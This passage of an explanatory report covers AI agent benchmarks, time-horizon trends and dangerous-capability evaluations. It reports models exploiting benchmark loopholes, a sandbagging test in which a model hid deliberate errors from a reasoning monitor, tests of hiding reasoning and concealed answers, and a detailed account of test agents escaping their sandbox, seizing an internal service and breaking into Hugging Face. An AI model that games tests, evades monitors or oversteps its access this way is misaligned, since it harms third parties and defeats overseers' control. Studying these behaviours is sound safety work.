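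Some models cheat much more than others. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often models exploit loopholes to score well without completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These rates don't carry over directly to other benchmarks, which have different loopholes. But they suggest that cheating adds less to the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, two of the leaders on Agents' Last Exam, than to those of many other models.

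### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Even an honest score on a sound task can overstate how well an agent would do in a job. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and found several parts of real work missing:

- The agent gets a single, fixed set of instructions. It can't ask what the client wants, show a draft or respond to feedback.
- GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply all the relevant material and little else. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated projects, but its designers built that mess on purpose.
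- The work has no connection to a company's policies, processes or strategy.
- The designers have removed private and proprietary information, which may make the data simpler.

Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with very high scores would not completely automate these jobs. People would instead spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking the agents' work.

Programming benchmarks show how much detailed instructions and narrow grading can affect scores. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* compares two sets of instructions for fixing a bug. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions take 5,888 characters and specify the functions to write. Snorkel's take 549 characters and read like a message from a colleague, describing the symptoms and leaving the agent to find the cause. Claude Opus 5.5 produces working solutions to 61.8% of Snorkel's tasks, but only 39.3% of its attempts also meet the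 standards for code quality.

METR (2025) found a similar gap. It examined agents' code that had passed every human-written test and estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to make it acceptable to the project, about a third of the time the original programmer took to do the whole job. METR calls the estimate very rough, and the agents it tested are now old.

In a real job, people can also check an agent's work, but the agent's score doesn't show how much checking it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on auditing medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

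A lack of realism in the tasks strengthens premise 2, since an agent that fails half of the tidy tasks would probably fail more than half of the messy originals. Poor elicitation and faulty tasks weaken the premise. These errors don't cancel out predictably, because their sizes differ across benchmarks and models.

### What a leaderboard entry must state

Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam gives each entry's harness, cost, running time and token use, and usually its reasoning effort. To compare two scores, a reader needs all of the following for both:

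- the exact model version, and whether a weaker variant or a fallback model did any of the tasks
- the harness, its tools, and whether a second agent reviewed the work
- the reasoning effort and the limits on time, tokens and money
- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks scored and the reason for leaving any out
- whether the score measures full passes, partial credit or comparisons with a professional's work
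- the number of tries, how they count towards the score, and the margin of error
- who or what graded the work, and how often that grader is wrong
- how many tasks the model refused or a filter blocked, and how these counted
- whether the agent could reach the web or earlier solutions, and whether anyone checked its runs for copying
- how the designers chose the tasks, which models they used as filters, and how many tasks are known to be faulty

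## How quickly do low scores rise?

Premise 3 of the argument from low scores is that agents will keep failing at most long, expert work for some years. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a client's standard in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Scores on other benchmarks have risen more slowly, but few benchmarks that testers keep rerunning have had low scores for as long as a year.

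### Four doublings in a year

Mazeika and colleagues reported the 2.5% when they released the index. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 15.8% in July, though some accounts give 16.1%. The evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

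The 41.3% belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, which led the ranking of November 10. From the first score to this one, the record doubled about four times in roughly 12.5 months:

log₂(41.3 / 2.5) ≈ 4.0 doublings

12.5 months / 4.0 ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

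That figure is less precise than it looks, because the first score, 2.5%, represents only six of 240 projects. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 5.3%, so the doubling time could be from about two and a half to four months.

Most of the rise since July also comes from one model, Fable 5.2. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Without Fable 5.2, the record would have risen from 15.8% to 21.3% in four months, a doubling time of more than nine months. Someone who checked the ranking just before Fable 5.2 was added could reasonably have concluded that progress was slowing.

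### Why the doubling has to stop

Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage can't exceed 100, so the doubling has to end. It would have to end before May 2027, when two more doublings would take the score to 165%.

A *log-odds* scale has no such ceiling. The odds of success are the share of successes divided by the share of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

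log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. If the log-odds rise steadily, the score rises fastest around 50% and then slows as it approaches 100%, which it never reaches.

| Date | Best score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 | −3.66 |
| Early 2026 | 4.2% | 0.043 | −3.14 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 0.188 | −1.67 |
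| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.702 | −0.35 |

The log-odds rose by 3.3 over the whole period, or about 0.26 a month. At that rate the best score would reach 50% in late December 2026, 90% in late August 2027 and 99% around the middle of 2028.

Four data points are too few to show that the rate is steady, so the later dates deserve little weight. Some projects may also be faulty, in which case the score will level off below 100%. The forecast for reaching 50% is more reliable. Without Fable 5.2, the log-odds rose by only about 0.09 a month after July, but even at that rate an agent starting from 41.3% would pass half of the projects by about March 2027.

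### How much the better set-up contributed

Part of the rise probably comes from changes to the set-up. By July, the Center for AI Safety had given agents more time, better software and a second agent as critic. The budget also rose to $50 or more per project, compared with at most $30 in the first runs, according to Scale Labs.

Nobody has rerun an old model in the new set-up, but the published scores put a rough limit on how much the set-up raised scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new set-up. If it was no better than the agents of October 2025, the set-up would explain the entire rise from 2.5% to 8.3%. Better models would still explain the fivefold rise from 8.3% to the record of 41.3%, which is about 60% of the total rise in log-odds.

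This limit isn't strict. Fable 5 had three times Opus 4.8's budget, although the Center for AI Safety set it higher because Fable 5 costs more per token. Stronger models may also benefit more from extra time and criticism than weaker ones do, in which case the rise in scores can't be split cleanly between the model and the extra time and criticism.

### Agents' Last Exam and its two versions

Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen more slowly. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 24.0%, and Snorkel AI now lists the same model in the same harness at 26.6%. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 38.2% on version 1. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.11 to 0.13 a month, depending on which GPT-5.5 score is the starting point. This is less than half the average rate on the Remote Labor Index.

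The gains extended to the hardest tier, where GPT-5.5 passed one of 38 tasks and Opus 5.5 passed six.

Moderate scores have also become much cheaper. Snorkel AI estimates that GPT-5.5's run cost $602. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, now passes 25.0% for $21.

Comparing scores across versions of the exam can exaggerate progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5% on version 1.1 is almost double the 24.0% from June, but the revised exam gives several models higher scores than the original did. Snorkel AI's results for version 1.1 overlap with the older list for these models:

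| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi Code | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.5% |

If the change of version helped GPT-6.2 Astra as much as it helped Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, measured in log-odds, its 47.5% would correspond to between 39% and 42% on version 1, and the true rise since June would be about 15 to 18 points rather than 23.5.

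There is no simple way to convert version 1 scores to version 1.1 scores, though, because two of the five models gained nothing from the revision. Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1 but leads it on version 1.1.

On the revised exam, premise 2 now depends on very few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's score corresponds to passing 58 of 122 tasks, and four more passes would put it above half.

### How METR measures time horizons

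Scores on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks eventually get so close to the maximum that they can't show further progress. METR's time horizon was meant to avoid this by measuring ability in hours of human work, which have no upper limit.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

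chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, so it is always shorter.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons from METR's chart:

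| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 at about 16 hours, above its aggressive projection of 13 hours 25 minutes for April. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a similar underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance to the median.

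The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent works unattended for 12 hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks near its own horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

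### How far to trust the hours

The error bars at the top of the chart are very wide. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to show where it fails. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The faster pace since o1 is harder to dismiss, because the doubling time since then would be under five months even if Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours.

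To measure more capable agents, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the completion times for most of the long tasks are estimates. METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set.

Critics also object to the choice of 50%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a graph based on succeeding half the time leaves out reliability, which is the main weakness of these models. The fitted curve gives an idea of how much this matters. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Horizons of 16 and 4 hours imply b = 1, and the curve then gives these lengths:

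| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at high reliability to do the same.

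Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. This could distort the time horizons a good deal without much changing how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with various allowances for error in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

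Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty. In the refit, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the faster growth since o1, because o1's time horizon was already past the easier range.

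### Where the method breaks down

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR compares the times it records for humans to those of a new hire or contractor who has never seen the project. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

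The method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. In METR's formula, that makes b zero or negative. A flat curve at 16% never crosses 50%, so it gives no horizon, and a rising curve would give the length above which the agent succeeds more than half the time. A horizon of 16 hours in software therefore can't be converted into a success rate for architecture or animation.

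Benchmark time horizons don't predict performance well even on software work inside AI companies. Naam compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Models were 80% reliable on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

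A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, real work would be only 20 months behind the benchmark. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. Staff probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which may explain part of the slower growth.

### A check across benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so a lucky score or a fault in a single test has less effect. It also has no fixed maximum. According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested.

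Progress in early 2026 looks less dramatic on the index than on METR's time-horizon chart. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, whose result on METR's chart alarmed many people, was close to the existing trend on the index. But that trend was rising steadily, so it doesn't support premise 3 either.

More recent evidence points to faster progress, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's own version of the index and found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Naam thinks some of this speedup was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, so the field as a whole may have accelerated less.

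An index built from benchmarks doesn't measure anything those benchmarks leave out. The two models that score highest on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard when Hong tested them.

### Scores that have stayed low

Scores have stayed low most clearly on tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from METR, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics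 by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is good.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested AI on its own staff's work. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, AI failed every task. Hong and colleagues report that by October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements. The share of requirements met has risen a great deal, but there is still no model that could replace an employee.

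Many other low scores are new. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, a test of code changes that span several files, and 21.2% on WorkplaceAgents, a test of professional work. Without earlier results for comparison, nobody can tell whether these scores are rising. A leaderboard can also look flat because testers have stopped updating it. The top three models on SlopCode Bench, for example, where the requirements change while the agent works, are GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, all several releases old.

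### New tests start low by design

Some benchmarks will always have low scores, however good agents become, because designers replace the ones agents have mastered. Hong and colleagues note that designers often set the difficulty of new tests by what current AI can do rather than by human performance.

The best models' scores on OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate ordinary software, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Its designers then released OSWorld 2.0, in which the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. The best score on the new version was 20.6%, more than 50 points lower, although no model had become worse.

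The new score didn't stay low for long either. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, according to Snorkel AI.

The same bias can make the first rise in scores look too steep, because later models would pass some of the selected tasks even if they were no better overall and just failed on different tasks.

### How long a low score stays true

| Test | Low score | Later score | Time between |
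|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | About 9 months |
| OSWorld | About 30%, July 2025 | About 75%, June 2026 | 11 months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6%, mid-2026 | 44.3%, by late November 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1 | 24.0%, June 2026 | 38.2%, by late November 2026 | About 5 months |
| GDPx | 12.0%, November 2, 2026 | 19.3%, November 26, 2026 | 24 days |

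Judging by these benchmarks, a specific low score is badly out of date within about three to twelve months. The claim that agents fail most of a test lasts longer, perhaps around a year. It stopped being true of OSWorld within 11 months of the 30% score. It has been true of the Remote Labor Index for 13 months so far, but now only narrowly.

The table probably somewhat exaggerates how quickly scores rise, because testers keep rerunning the benchmarks where scores change. Even so, premise 3 requires agents to keep failing for several years, and none of these tests gives it much support. Its best support comes from a few small tests of work that depends on judgement.

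Claims based on low scores often stay in circulation after the scores have risen. The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* stated that agents fail at 97% of real remote work, which matched the results when the index came out. The failure rate had fallen to 84% by July 2026 and 59% by November. In mid-November, Epoch AI's description of the index still put current scores in the low single digits.

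## What do tests for dangerous capabilities show?

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests skills such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. Its results are more direct evidence about the risk of catastrophe than agents' scores on freelance projects and office work. The latest results vary widely by type of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating in cybersecurity and its second-highest in biology, but neither rating in AI self-improvement.

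These results bear on premise 2 of the argument from low scores, that agents fail at most work of the kind a catastrophe would require. That premise has become hard to defend in cybersecurity.

### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

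| Area | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | High |
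| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Below High |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

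Only some of these thresholds concern autonomous harm. The High threshold in biology is about helping a person, so a High rating there is evidence about misuse. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is about what a model can do without human guidance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July 8, has four thresholds:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
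- New chemical and biological weapons: AI can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly, so that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
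- Automated research: AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

The threshold for misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) is the most relevant to autonomous catastrophe, and a model needs only moderate skill to meet it. Most of the danger comes from the access and trust people give the system. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, without making it more capable.

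Anthropic's list has no threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI gave its first Critical rating.

Thresholds also constrain companies less than they seem to. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change too. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the 2025 definitions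 to rate Astra in September.

### Exploiting known flaws in software

An *exploit* uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner doesn't allow. ExploitBench tests whether an agent can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the fix that V8's developers later wrote. It earns full credit for a flaw if it can run any code it chooses in at least one of five attempts.

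Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memorised flaws may have inflated Astra's score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then got in through a different one it recalled from its training data.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The fall from 100% to 39.0% probably exaggerates how much Astra relied on memory, because the second score seems to be an average over individual attempts, which is a stricter measure than the best of five. If OpenAI had counted the flaws that Astra exploited at least once, the score would be a multiple of 5%. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in its exploits.

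ExploitGym is larger and gives no partial credit. Its 869 challenges cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into a working exploit against a remote target. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 30.3%.

Even a pass rate of 42.4% corresponds to about 368 working exploits (0.424 × 869), and an attacker needs to exploit only one flaw that the target still has. The main limit on this evidence is that the agents had a great deal of help. The test supplied the flaw, and the targets were isolated programs that nobody was monitoring.

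Astra needed less help on SRE-Bench, where an agent has to work out how a finished program behaves without seeing its source code. The designers derived the 262 test programs from 19 that they wrote privately, so the model could not have memorised them. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

### Attacking hardened targets

OpenAI had to test Astra on *hardened* systems, which have extra layers of defence, to decide whether it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave the model a widely used browser and operating system, the source code for both, and standard research tools. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. The experts watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

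After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

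On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical.

Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, make the rating look less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

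The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but the public evidence describes only two in any detail. OpenAI may have more evidence than it can publish, because it is withholding product names while the flaws remain unpatched. Irregular's tests, unlike those by OpenAI's experts, did not allow public internet access, so they may have understated what the model can do. The rating could be slightly premature and still be a sensible precaution, because the framework requires stronger safeguards before a danger materialises.

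Irregular's other tests suggest that Astra is still unreliable in long attacks and weak at evading detection. It succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. On shorter challenges, it succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. Weakness at evasion matters more in practice than in a laboratory, because an agent attacking a power grid or a bank would face defenders who notice it and respond.

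People also chose the targets and set the goals in all these tests, and OpenAI ran its exploit tests without the production safeguards. The version available to ordinary users refuses to write exploits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. These protections reduce what a malicious user can do with the public model, but they don't apply in the same way to models inside a company's own test systems, where the most serious incident of 2026 began.

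### Biology

OpenAI uses four sets of questions to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The questions focus on laboratory problems because OpenAI thinks hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. In one set, experts took procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and asked how to fix the result.

OpenAI bases the bar for each test on how experts performed. On three tests, the bar is about the score that only the best fifth of experts reach. On the test of *tacit knowledge*, which people usually learn only by doing the work, the bar is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

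| Test | Questions | Expert bar | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper bound because it counts every refused question as correct. Refusals matter most on the tacit-knowledge test. The two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers on 16. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%, which is still above the bar.

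Astra is therefore above the bar on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High, which the company describes as a precaution. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may not be able to get an untrained person through the experiment. A more direct test is a wet-lab uplift study, in which researchers measure how much access to a model improves people's laboratory work. OpenAI says further studies of this kind could change its conclusion.

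The tests for the Critical threshold gave very different results. They measure whether a model can make predictions that would help someone design a new pathogen, using harmless stand-ins such as viruses that infect only bacteria. Astra fell short of OpenAI's bar on all four:

| Prediction task | Bar | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered versions of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
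| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

On the first task, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, and on the coronavirus task it led by only 0.02. Neither result shows the kind of large gain Astra made in hacking. One likely reason is that a computer can check an exploit in seconds, while checking a biological prediction usually takes an experiment, so developers have much less biological data to train on.

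These bars are uncertain. OpenAI set the newer ones partly by surveying 14 outside experts and says that choosing them was difficult. The tests can also have flaws that a score doesn't reveal. In an older test, which OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the one protein among five that would bind to a target. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0.0%. A score that far below chance probably reflects the test's format more than Astra's knowledge of proteins.

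SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately. On question-based tests, Astra set a record of 57.8% in virology but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens. The gains were clearer when it worked as an agent. A version of Astra without its trained refusals rebuilt AI models for biology from published papers, reaching 83% of the models' published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same version gave the first fully successful answer on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would work in practice.

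All these results depend on the model having tried its best. To find out whether Astra could hide a lack of effort, OpenAI instructed it to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

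### Running without people

OpenAI calls an AI's ability to run and spread without people "autonomous replication and adaptation" and lists it as a subject for research. It has set no High or Critical threshold for this ability, so Astra has no rating for it. Anthropic's policy also has no separate threshold for self-copying AI, although its threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger.

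METR's two assessments remain the most direct evidence. They suggest that AI agents were unlikely to survive in the outside world as of November 2025, but that small, fragile deployments inside AI companies were plausible by spring 2026.

More recent tests cover the ability to avoid notice, which such a system would need. AI companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before they act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing down its reasoning. Astra was 50% reliable on problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra also controlled its written reasoning much better. It obeyed 93% of the time when restricted in what it could write, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

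The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether the model does so. It ran out of time for tests in which Astra worked as an agent. It also noted that memorised problems may have inflated the 31-minute figure.

OpenAI's tests point to a limit on these abilities. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard math problems while writing software, and to hide each answer in the code. A monitor that could see everything the model did always noticed. Astra can hide a short chain of reasoning, but it apparently can't yet do long, complicated planning without leaving a trace. An AI system trying to survive on its own for months would need a lot of complicated planning, so this is somewhat reassuring as long as people read the traces.

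### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents working on ExploitGym broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

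Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have useful material, including solutions. This was the same behavior that inflated programming scores when agents copied published fixes, except that here the agents had to break into another company to look for answers.

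The warning signs go back to May, when agents that couldn't reach files they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply software packages. By late June, agents had taken control of that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. The service crashed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline the next day, and testing resumed on July 7.

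On July 8 the agents started a new message board and used another unknown flaw to reach the internet. They found and shared working login credentials for Hugging Face that were publicly exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also exploited one other outside service.

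OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until July 19. By then Hugging Face had announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it. Its investigators eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The harm was far below the thresholds for a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products, and the known losses at Hugging Face were credentials, limited internal data and code. Missing safeguards, the exposed credentials and the decision in June to let the test continue all made the intrusion easier. Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI, though OpenAI (2026) says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

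Even so, the intrusion is stronger evidence of autonomous ability than any of the test scores. The agents themselves chose the target, a real company's live system, and kept going for days with no human direction. Many of their attempts could fail without stopping the intrusion, because when one agent found a way in, it posted the result and the others built on it. A single agent's chance of succeeding at a task is a poor guide to what a group like this can do.

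The intrusion doesn't show that the agents could have survived outside OpenAI. They were running in its test environment, on its computers, and were only trying to get the answers to a test.

### Other escapes and OpenAI's response

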